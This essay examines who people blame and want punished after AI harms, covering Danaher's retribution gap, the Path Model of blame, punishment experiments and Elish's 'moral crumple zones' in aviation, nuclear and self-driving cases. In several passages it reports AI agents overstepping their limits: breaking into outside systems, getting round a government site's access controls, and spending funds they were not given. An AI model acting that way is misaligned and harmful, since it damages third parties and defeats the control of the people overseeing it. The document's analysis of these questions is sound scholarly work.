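# Public demand for punishment after AI harms, and what it means for the design of oversight

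## What blame and punishment are, and how researchers measure them

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system hurts someone, victims and onlookers often want somebody punished. The system is a poor candidate because it cannot be jailed and has no money of its own to take. The people around it may be poor candidates too, because they did not intend the harm and perhaps could not have stopped it. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have studied who or what people want to punish in such cases. Their findings bear on the design of oversight, the arrangements by which people monitor AI systems and answer for them. The subject has become pressing with the spread of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user by operating other software. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen,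 Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites these incidents among its reasons for asking who should be liable.

Suppose a man asks an AI agent to make him some money and goes to bed. Overnight the agent breaks into several hundred bank accounts and moves the balances into his. Besides the agent and the victims, four parties are involved. The developer built the agent, the deployer sells access to it, the man used it, and an operator on the deployer's staff was assigned to supervise it that night, along with dozens of other agents. Which of them is responsible depends a good deal on what "responsible" means.

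### Four kinds of responsibility

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher borrows distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility means having helped bring about the harm. The agent bears it because its actions emptied the accounts, and the man bears it because his request set the agent going. Moral responsibility also requires that whoever caused the harm had the right mental capacities and exercised them at the time. Danaher divides liability into compensatory liability, which is a duty to pay the victims back, and punitive liability, which is exposure to suffering and public condemnation for the wrong.

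A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian causes the injury, is to blame for it, pays damages and goes to jail, so all four fall on one person. In the bank case, no single party bears all four. The agent broke in but, on Danaher's view, lacks the capacities that blame requires. The sleeping user may have to give the money back although he meant no harm. The deployer might owe the bank for its losses under strict liability, a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault, or under vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for what another, such as an employee, did. If neither the user nor the deployer pays, a public insurance fund could.

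Punishment is harder to transfer to someone else than the duty to pay compensation. An insurance fund can reimburse a bank, but it cannot serve someone's prison sentence. Danaher, following the standard retributive view, reserves punishment for people who intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the observation that when older machines caused harm, someone usually deserved blame because someone was in control. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts, could freely form a decision and had alternatives to choose from. The operating manual determines who had that control. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is at fault, but if the candle explodes, which no user expects, the manufacturer is at fault.

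Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The elevator had been changing its own settings to suit the building's traffic, and the manufacturer could no longer predict what it would do. The manufacturer also could not have removed the error beforehand, because a system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes in order to learn. Matthias uses "responsibility gap" for the growing class of machine actions that nobody controls well enough to take responsibility for. He thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so it must change its moral practice and its laws to deal with the gap.

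Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a harder case, in which an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier had done it. Sparrow considers blaming the designers, the officer who ordered the weapon's use, or the machine itself. But the designers built it to make its own choices, the officer did not control those choices, and nobody can punish a machine. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this the classic statement of the argument. Matthias wants to repair the practice of holding people responsible, but Sparrow concludes that armies should not use the weapons.

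The size of the responsibility gap in the bank case is debatable. Nobody at the developer could have predicted which accounts the agent would empty, or that it would empty any that night. But after the break-ins of 2026, developers can foresee this general kind of harm, and Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly warning of its dangers. A developer that knows its agents sometimes break into things begins to resemble a seller who knows its candles sometimes explode. Danaher's "retribution gap" is the mismatch between people's wish to punish and the absence of anyone who deserves it. Whether the bank case has such a gap depends on whether the developer was grossly negligent, which would justify punishment.

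### What people want from punishment

A court that jailed the user could have several aims. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw, in *Crime Because Punishment?*, list the usual ones. Deterrence means making him, or others like him, afraid to do the same thing. Incapacitation means physically preventing him from doing it again, and rehabilitation means changing him so that restraint is no longer needed. The court might also make him repay the victims. Retribution differs in kind because it means giving him what he deserves, whether or not any good comes of it.

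Public condemnation fits more than one item on this list. Punishing someone sends a message as well as imposing a hardship, and the message can serve retributive or practical purposes. Bregant and colleagues describe experiments by the legal scholar Kenworthey Bilz in which punishing an offender lowered his social standing and raised that of his victim. If the same is true of AI harms, a victim misses out on that rise in standing, besides any financial loss, when no punishment follows.

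Some philosophers combine the aims of punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* entry describes a mixed theory in which only people who deserve punishment may be punished, and the reason to punish them is the good consequences. Under that theory, a court could not jail a blameless operator to make other operators more alert, even if it worked well.

To find out which aim ordinary people have, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, inferred it from the sentences people hand out. Asking people directly does not settle the question, since they tend to agree with every justification a researcher offers. Somebody who punishes to deter should be harsher on crimes that are hard to detect, because the size of the penalty has to make up for the low odds of capture, whereas desert should lead people to ignore detection and consider how bad the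 act was.

In their first study, 336 Princeton students each read a short account of a deliberate crime and recommended a punishment. In one version, the culprit had either embezzled from his employer or illegally dumped toxic waste for profit, and the crime was either easy or very hard to detect. In another, he had always embezzled, but he either sent the money to the company's underpaid workers overseas or spent it on high living and gambling debts. A third version varied how much publicity the sentence would get. On a scale from 1 to 7, the less blameworthy culprits received an average punishment of 4.1, which meant several months in jail, and the more blameworthy received 5.4, slightly more than a year. The factors relevant to deterrence, detectability and publicity, changed the averages by only about a tenth of a point, which was not statistically significant.

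In a second study, the researchers asked 96 students to sentence the same culprit again, once by desert and once for deterrence. Sentencing by desert hardly changed their original answers (3.7 against 3.8). Sentencing for deterrence raised the average to 4.8, whatever the facts of the case, as if deterrence meant more punishment. In a third study, 351 students said they supported both philosophies, and they wanted a company to put more effort into preventing future crimes than into catching the culprit. Their sentences still followed desert alone. The paper's abstract refers to "strongly stated preferences for deterrence theory", which overstates the students' support a little. When asked directly, they leaned slightly towards desert (5.4 against 4.7), and they preferred prevention only in the question about resources.

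Other studies reached similar conclusions. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), participants punished more serious offences more heavily but took no account of how likely the offender was to reoffend. Carlsmith's *On Justifying Punishment* (2008) used two nationally representative samples, of 133 and 125 people, instead of students. Participants rated laws built on deterrence as fair in the abstract but frequently rejected what those laws did in particular cases. A 2008 review by Carlsmith and Darley gathers six lines of such evidence. According to Danaher's summary, one is that people are unlikely to support restorative justice, an alternative to ordinary sentencing, if it includes no retribution.

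Carlsmith and colleagues name the main limits of their 2002 findings. The participants were students, the cases were invented, and the questions concerned a single offender, whereas a question about crime policy in general might have brought out more concern for deterrence. For AI harms, a more important limit is that every culprit in the three studies was a person who had done wrong on purpose. The studies show how people treat a known culprit, but after an AI harm people often disagree about who or what the culprit is.

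### How people decide whom to blame

The most detailed account of that earlier stage is the Path Model, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, built from several decades of experiments. An observer works through a series of judgements, and the path forks at the third:

1. Something happened that broke a norm. Money has vanished from the accounts.
2. Somebody, a person or a group, caused it. If nobody did, the observer may be angry or sad, but there is no one to blame.
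3. That party did it intentionally, or did not.
4. If intentionally, the observer considers the reasons. Good reasons, such as self-defence, reduce blame, and selfish ones increase it.
5. If unintentionally, the observer asks whether the party had an obligation to prevent the event and then whether it had the capacity to, which covers both foreseeing the event and being able to stop it.

The user in the bank case falls under the unintentional branch, so his blame depends on whether he had a duty to check what "make me some money" might lead to and whether he could have guessed. The operator's job clearly includes a duty to prevent harm, but it is doubtful that someone watching dozens of agents has the capacity to do so. Under the model, an operator with a duty and no real power to act on it should get little blame. The agent is harder to place because Malle and colleagues restrict blame to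 parties that can understand norms and adjust their behaviour to them, and observers may or may not think an AI system can do this.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. It is strong for intention, where even five-year-olds treat deliberate harm as worse than accidental harm. Obligation matters most for an overseer, but Malle and colleagues call the direct evidence for it sparse, because most studies describe only people who clearly had a duty. One exception, a 1986 study, found that people blame those higher in a hierarchy more. Judgements of capacity depend on which alternatives come to mind. In one experiment, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to seat belts, so how an investigator describes a failure could well change who is blamed.

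Critics doubt that people go through the steps in this order. Carlsmith and colleagues describe four experiments by the psychologist Mark Alicke in which participants named a driver, rather than an oil slick or a blind intersection, as the cause of an accident when his errand was immoral but not when it was moral. The moral verdict there seems to come before the causal judgement. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, call theories of this sort "blame-early" and contrast them with "blame-late" theories, in which the verdict follows inferences about the person's mind. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, suggests a process that runs in both directions and repeats. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, raise the possibility that victim-blaming does not fit the standard models at all.

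The 2014 version of the model allows for some of this, since its steps can merge or change order when the observer already knows the answer to a later one. It is probably safest to read the list as an inventory of the grounds people give for blame. People have to give grounds for blame in a way they don't for anger. Malle and colleagues point out that it is acceptable to say "I am just angry at her, I don't know why", but not "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why".

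### Three ways of measuring

Most of the research uses vignette experiments, in which people read a short invented case, with details varied at random, and then rate the parties. One vignette in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) is close to the bank case, except that the user explicitly tells the AI to infiltrate accounts at a named bank. By changing such a detail for half the readers, researchers can measure how much it matters. The ratings are considered opinions about a stranger's imaginary misfortune, and participants give up nothing by expressing them.

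In studies of costly punishment, participants play economic games with real money and can give up part of their own earnings to reduce those of a player who has broken a norm. Zinchenko and Klucharev (2017), in *The Emerging Neuroscience of Third-Party Punishment*, distinguish punishment by the injured player from punishment by a bystander with no money at stake, whose position is closer to the public's. Researchers have also run such games with a computer as the player who breaks the norm. The method measures willingness to act, but the offence is usually minor, such as an unfair split of a small sum, and much less serious than emptying someone's bank account.

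In mock-jury studies, participants divide up legal fault. Nguyen and colleagues first taught 199 American participants three tests: whether a party took too little care, whether the harm would have happened without that party's conduct, and whether the harm was foreseeable. They also turned the Path Model's steps into yes-or-no questions about each party. The participants then assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and did it again after learning that the law does not let an AI system bear fault. In a last round, some saw a calculator that converted their percentages into compensation. These percentages measure the parties' relative fault, not the juror's anger, so a ruined manuscript and a death could produce the same split. The percentages also lead to a payment, and a juror who makes the deployer pay is not necessarily asking for it to be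 punished.

Ratings of blame need the same caution. Brink and Nelkin (2024) report the common view among philosophers that punishment expresses blame and is justified only when blaming its target is fitting. On this view, blame is a condition of punishment, but blaming someone does not amount to demanding that they be punished. Someone who rates the deployer's blame at six out of seven in the bank case may want a prosecution, or may be content with a refund and an apology.

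Researchers have sometimes combined blame and the wish to punish in a single score. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, point to a study of accidents involving self-driving vehicles in which the blame score included a question about whether the engineer should be "punished", the company "punished financially" and the vehicle "destroyed". Such a score cannot show whether blame leads to a wish to punish, because it partly measures that wish.

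Some evidence also suggests that disrupting brain activity can change people's willingness to punish without changing their judgments. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, a review, describes experiments that used magnetic pulses to disrupt an area at the front of the right hemisphere while people played economic games. The players became less willing to pay to punish someone who had treated them unfairly, but they still judged the treatment to be just as unfair. Fairness is not quite the same as blame, so the result is at most suggestive for ratings of blame.

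## The argument that no one will deserve the punishment people want

Danaher's 2016 argument about the retribution gap concerned everyday machines such as self-driving cars and robot carers, and set military uses aside. The argument covers software too, because it depends on "autonomous power", a term Danaher takes from the computer scientist Thomas Hellström. It means how much a machine can do, and in how many kinds of surroundings, without a person's input. A landmine has very little, since it can only detonate. A drone that a pilot flies by remote control has none, and if it kills the wrong person, the pilot is to blame. A self-driving car has a good deal, and so does the agent that emptied the bank accounts overnight.

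In paraphrase, the argument has six steps:

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people want to blame and punish it, or someone responsible for it. Many philosophers think they are right to.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more such outcomes.
3. So people will want to punish robots, or the people who make them.
4. But neither the robots nor their makers will be appropriate targets.
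5. If people are looking for an appropriate target and there isn't one, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will open a retribution gap.

Danaher supports the claim about what people want with evidence that people readily see agency where there is none, that every human society punishes, and that people in experiments give up money to punish those who break a group's norms. Carlsmith and Darley found that people punish according to what they think the wrongdoer deserves. Nearly all of this evidence concerns human wrongdoers, so the argument is weakest when it extends these findings to machines. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) gives that extension some support, since its participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they doubted that doing so would achieve retribution or deterrence.

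The claim that machines will cause more harm is empirical too. Danaher mentions a robot that killed a worker at a German car plant in 2015, which some people called the first robot homicide. His claim doesn't require robots to be more dangerous than people, because even very safe machines will cause more harm in total if they do more of the work. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Atherton (2026) counts another 148 entries between May and July 2026, though some concern older events. These totals depend on press coverage and on how hard the editors look, so the rate of increase is uncertain, but I know of no reason to doubt the direction.

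### Why money closes one gap and not the other

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard. Many courts count only harm that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. Danaher, following the law professor Ryan Calo, thinks such a claim can fail when a learning machine causes the harm. The manufacturer plainly owes its customers a duty of care but may have been unable to foresee what the machine would learn to do. The victim would then have nobody to recover the loss from, which Danaher calls a compensation gap.

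Legislators can close that gap because compensation is worth the same to the victim whoever pays it. Strict liability, vicarious liability and social insurance funds all separate the duty to pay from fault.

Retribution requires that the person being punished deserves it. A legislature could make developers criminally liable for whatever their agents do, without proof of fault, but that would not make the developers deserve prison.

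Punishing a substitute may also fail to satisfy the victim. Ungless and colleagues cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied by punishing someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. Danaher offers the same view as a guess.

### Why the machine is not culpable

The fourth premise, that there will be no appropriate target, is a moral claim. People may well blame somebody, but Danaher argues that they would usually be wrong to do so. He accepts that a robot or its makers will sometimes deserve blame, and claims only that such cases become harder to find as robots become more autonomous.

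To be culpable, the agent in the bank case would have to know that its actions would or could do harm, and either intend the harm or be reckless or grossly negligent about it. Some philosophers add that it would have to be conscious of these mental states. Danaher doubts that robots can meet these conditions. There are long-standing arguments that a programmed system cannot really mean or want anything. The successful systems of 2016, such as chess programs and face recognisers, worked by extracting rules from enormous datasets, and didn't need anything corresponding to a belief or an intention. A machine with a more humanlike mind might still be insensitive to moral reasons. He adds that people have already tried punishing one kind of nonhuman agent, the corporation, and were generally dissatisfied. After the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers punished as well as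 the banks.

The comparison with chess programs is weaker than it was. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether its actions were "ethical", but it carried on. Another model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". If a human employee had left notes like these, a prosecutor would use them as evidence of a guilty mind.

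The inference is weaker for a language model, which has learned from human writing how people reason about right and wrong. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that responsibility requires a capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair, and that a system can appear to have these without having them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of break-ins by its own models and withdrew an earlier account of what the models had believed, because that account relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs. Danaher's conclusion about the machine may still be right, but he can no longer support it by pointing out that successful AI systems work nothing like a reasoning person. He has to rely more on contested views about what a mind is.

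### Why so little blame reaches the makers

Danaher expects people to try to blame the manufacturers and programmers, but he sees two obstacles. One is that a learning machine can behave in ways its makers neither intended nor were reckless about, especially when they build it from existing packages of code and run it alongside other complicated systems. The makers then lack the state of mind needed to be blamed for the harm.

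Even if some fault remains, it is slight, and many people share it. Suppose 300 engineers worked on the bank agent and each was a little careless. Each might deserve a reprimand. But 300 reprimands do not add up to a punishment that fits several hundred emptied bank accounts, and no engineer deserves a heavier penalty because 299 colleagues were careless too. So people can be at fault for a grave harm without any of them deserving a severe punishment.

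Danaher rejects the objection that building any machine with that much autonomy is reckless. He argues that the law does not treat the makers of other useful devices as culpable whenever someone misuses them, and that it would be unfair to punish designers for behaviour they could not reasonably have expected.

Developers can reasonably anticipate much more than they could in 2016, because they now test their models before release and publish some of the misbehaviour they find. By mid-October 2026, according to Forlini, OpenAI had described 19 cases on a public page. Anthropic wrote that its break-ins were not a new kind of failure, and that it had already reported milder forms of the behaviour behind them in its system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. A developer that has published such findings can't plausibly say it never thought of the possibility.

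Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that developers create the unpredictability themselves, because they choose performance over systems they can interpret and deliberately give up direct control. He imagines an agent that manages a house and switches on the stove while the resident is asleep, starting a fire. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that sequence of events, but physical injury from a malfunctioning agent is a foreseeable category of harm, and he thinks American courts should treat it as one. His subject is ordinary negligence, which falls short of Danaher's standard for punishment. Still, if Abungu is right, failing to foresee exactly how the harm would happen is a poor excuse, and the question becomes what precautions the developer took against a danger it knew about.

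Some of the same evidence favours Danaher. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. Most of OpenAI's cases dated from May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. A company may know that a model sometimes cuts corners without knowing that it will break into a stranger's server.

I also think the fourth premise, about thinly shared blame, holds for most of the people who build these systems but is doubtful for the few who decide to release them. Killoran and Park point out that investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace a failure completely, but that people are still responsible for particular decisions about design and deployment. An engineer who wrote a small part of the bank agent is roughly in the position Danaher describes. An executive who read a report that the agent breaks into things, and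 released it with weak safeguards anyway, is much closer to ordinary recklessness.

If test results can make a developer punishable, the developer has a reason to test less or to write less down. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) raises a related worry about civil liability, which he calls "actively perverse" in certain respects because society relies on the developers themselves to discover and understand the risks. The threat of prison would presumably make the problem worse.

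### Blaming the machine anyway

In an episode of the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, the hotel owner Basil Fawlty shouts at his broken-down car and thrashes it with a branch. Danaher uses the scene to illustrate the objection that if people treat machines as persons and are content to punish them, their wish for retribution has a target and the gap disappears.

Some experiments support the objection. In a 2006 study that Danaher describes, people held a delivery robot more responsible the more autonomy it had. As machines improve, blame might therefore pass from the makers to the machine without ever lacking a target. But blame also depended on things that have nothing to do with whether a robot deserves it. People in the same study blamed the robot less when it explained what it was doing, and people in another study held robots less responsible the less human the robots looked.

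Danaher has two replies. The practical one is that many machines, including cars and military drones, which may do the most harm, have no reason to look human, so the wish to punish would often go unmet. The more important one is that retributivists care whether the target deserves punishment, and people who punish a machine because it has a face have tricked themselves into thinking they found a culprit.

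He then warns that a company might have a strong incentive to build machines that attract blame, because the blame would otherwise fall on the company. Given the experiments, such a machine would be humanlike and would explain little about what it was doing. This is most worrying when the company is at fault.

Companies now make chatbots humanlike for ordinary commercial reasons, whereas in 2016 a manufacturer would have had to go out of its way to do so. Mello and colleagues had 309 people talk with a chatbot and found that they trusted it more when its language was more humanlike. In a second study, 430 people read about an AI home assistant and blamed the AI itself more when it was humanlike. A company could therefore gain some protection from blame without planning to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns of companies that evade blame by attributing failures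 to their AI "agent". Air Canada has already tried to distance itself from its chatbot's output, as Ungless and colleagues note, but a tribunal held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's accuracy as for its website's.

It is less clear whether humanlike design protects a company. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) gave 180 people cases based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas, and asked them to divide responsibility among four parties. On average, they assigned 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and only 8% to the AI. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much of a mind the AI had. Each extra point was associated with about four percentage points more responsibility for the AI and three fewer for the company.

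Since the shares had to total 100%, a larger share for the AI meant less for the other parties. In a later experiment, Joo described the AI to some participants as a tall 30-year-old man with a dog and a favourite film, and had everyone rate each party separately. The company's blame did not fall, according to a press summary, Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*. Mello and colleagues found that participants who held the AI more responsible held its maker less responsible (a correlation of −0.68), but a correlation across participants does not establish that making the assistant humanlike reduced the company's blame. Danaher's warning is plausible but unproven, because there is fairly good evidence that humanlike design draws blame to the machine but only weak evidence that it takes blame away from the company.

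### Why it is a gap at all

A retributivist might find this puzzling, because if nobody deserves punishment, no guilty person has escaped it and justice has been done. Danaher grants the point. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) reports a similar view from the philosopher Daniel Tigard, who holds that if neither the machine nor any human can properly be held responsible, the demand for a responsible party is ill-founded and there is no gap to fill.

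Danaher answers that the gap is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves. If a child drowned by accident and the residents of the town were convinced it was murder, there would be no murderer to catch, but the sheriff would still have a serious problem, and any neighbour the town already disliked would be at risk of being blamed. A retributivist has a particular reason to worry about that neighbour, because retributivism forbids punishing people who don't deserve it.

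So the argument depends on many people being drawn to retributivism, whether or not it is true. It also follows that the gap can close either because someone turns out to deserve the punishment or because people stop wanting it. In the 2022 paper, Danaher himself welcomes some responsibility gaps, namely those in tragic choices, where every option wrongs someone and blaming whoever decides may be unfair. One example is a doctor's decision about which of two patients gets the only ventilator. He suggests handing some of these choices to reliable machines and compensating people through social insurance if unexpected harm follows. That doesn't help with the bank case, since emptying strangers' accounts is not a tragic choice.

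### Three predictions

Danaher predicts three consequences of a retribution gap. He presents them as risks or possibilities, so a single case would not confirm or refute them.

People will try to satisfy the wish to punish by scapegoating targets who don't deserve it, and others will exploit that wish. Danaher's examples are manufacturers who steer blame towards their robots, and courts that stretch gross negligence or command responsibility, the doctrine that holds commanders answerable for their troops' crimes, to reach the makers. The prediction would gain support if people who had little control over a system were convicted or fired. It would look wrong if prosecutors and juries regularly examined such cases, found nobody seriously at fault and punished no one. Danaher says little about the person supervising the machine when it fails, who may be the easiest target.

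Danaher's prediction of damage to the rule of law draws on the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban, who think most people share fairly fixed intuitions about what is wrong and how much punishment it deserves. If the law strays too far from those intuitions, people lose trust in it and may turn to vigilantism. Confirming this would take evidence that trust in the courts falls, or revenge attacks rise, after AI harms that go unpunished, and that these effects are smaller after similar harms that lead to punishment. An attack on an AI company would not be enough by itself, because the attacker might be acting out of fear for his job or fear of the technology. Evidence that victims and the public mostly accept compensation and a proper explanation would count against the prediction.

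If AI repeatedly causes harm for which no one is to blame, people could become less attached to retribution and more open to reformers who want criminal law to focus on reducing harm. Signs of this shift would be legislatures responding to AI harms with compensation funds and safety investigations instead of prosecutions, and voters coming to favour the same approach to other offences. Harsher criminal penalties after each incident would suggest the opposite.

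The last two predictions are in tension. Vigilantism is likely if people's intuitions about punishment are fixed, but reformers can succeed only if those intuitions can change, as Robinson and Kurzban's critics believe they can. Both predictions could come true in different countries, or among different people in the same country, but strong evidence for either would make the other less likely.

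## The argument that the nearest human takes the blame

Unlike Danaher, who fears a retribution gap, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish fears that people will find somebody to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the machine when it failed.

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to reduce the force on the driver. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Here the person absorbs the impact, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and sold it. Elish considers this more than ordinary scapegoating because the way companies build automated systems, and the way governments regulate them, can steer blame to the operator without anyone intending it.

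Aviation is her clearest example. Software now controls an airliner for most of a flight, but a US federal regulation still makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld that rule. Regulators certify the autopilot separately, as a piece of software, and don't certify how well it and the pilot work together. The autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it meets that standard while handing over an aircraft in trouble, and the pilot fails to recover, only the pilot can be found to have failed.

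Pilots who mostly monitor a computer get less practice at flying, and their attention drops as the automation improves, so they are least prepared to fly when the computer hands control back. After an accident, journalists have to explain it quickly, and "human error" in their stories generally means the operator's error, not the designer's. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer, but she objects to who is held responsible for the accidents that still happen.

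### Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup pumps started. But a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, so the backup water couldn't get through. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, which let cooling water drain out.

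The operators had plenty of alarms but lacked the facts they needed. Nothing in the control room indicated that the valves were in the wrong position. No instrument directly showed how much cooling water was left in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted, although no deaths were directly attributable to the accident.

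Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. An Associated Press story about the regulator's report opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. A presidential commission recognised problems throughout the plant, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". That is true, since the operators did turn off the pumps, but Elish objects that it leaves out the managers, who had known about the clogging for weeks without shutting the reactor down, and who had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

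### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it needs those readings. The aircraft also lost the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up. A recorded voice soon warned of a stall, which pilots correct by pushing the nose down.

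Elish writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover at this point. But the junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that largely flew themselves, and the cockpit gave them poor information about what was happening. Neither could feel what the other was doing with the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

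French investigators cited the sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, the pilots' training and the crew's responses, but American news outlets led with the pilots. A CNN story did not mention until its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

In May 2026, a Paris appeals court overturned the 2023 acquittal of Air France and Airbus and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. Both companies said they would appeal, so the ruling may not stand. Airbus (2026) objected that it contradicted both the public prosecutor's submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case.

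The conviction supports Elish's view that the early coverage said too little about the companies, but it also shows that blame can shift after that coverage. In this case the shift took 17 years, and not all the families were satisfied with the result. The president of one victims' association said that justice had "absolutely been done", according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), but the Brazilian head of another told AP (2026) that he remained unsatisfied.

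### A case where the operator escaped blame

Elish also describes a case that didn't produce a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed a wrong series of commands quickly, the machine could deliver radiation while its screen showed that it hadn't, so the technician would deliver it again. *The New York Times* attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake", and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer.

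Elish points to two differences. The technician could learn that something was wrong only from patients who reported pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents.

Elish chose all of these cases because they illustrate her idea or its limits. They can show that the pattern occurs and how it comes about, but not how common it is. To find that out, someone would have to collect accidents involving automation without knowing in advance who was blamed, then count how often it was the nearest human. Her subject is also public perception of fault, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Experiments on shared driving can at least measure whether ordinary people lean towards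 blaming the human.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

When Elish published her paper, prosecutors were still deciding what to do about a death in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car, in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

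The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber's engineers had made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it changed the label it ignored her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

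Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, where investigators concluded she had put her personal phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her last downward glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

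She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said that she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, and that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, she was distracted by work for her employer. She pleaded guilty, so no jury decided which account was true.

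The NTSB also found serious failings at Uber's self-driving division. The division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut each car's crew from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

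Uber had some warning. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and fired nine of them. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes company leaders pressing crews to "crush miles". Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers to urge them to put a second operator back in each car.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. By regulation, the NTSB does not assign blame, but "probable cause" is easy to mistake for a finding of fault.

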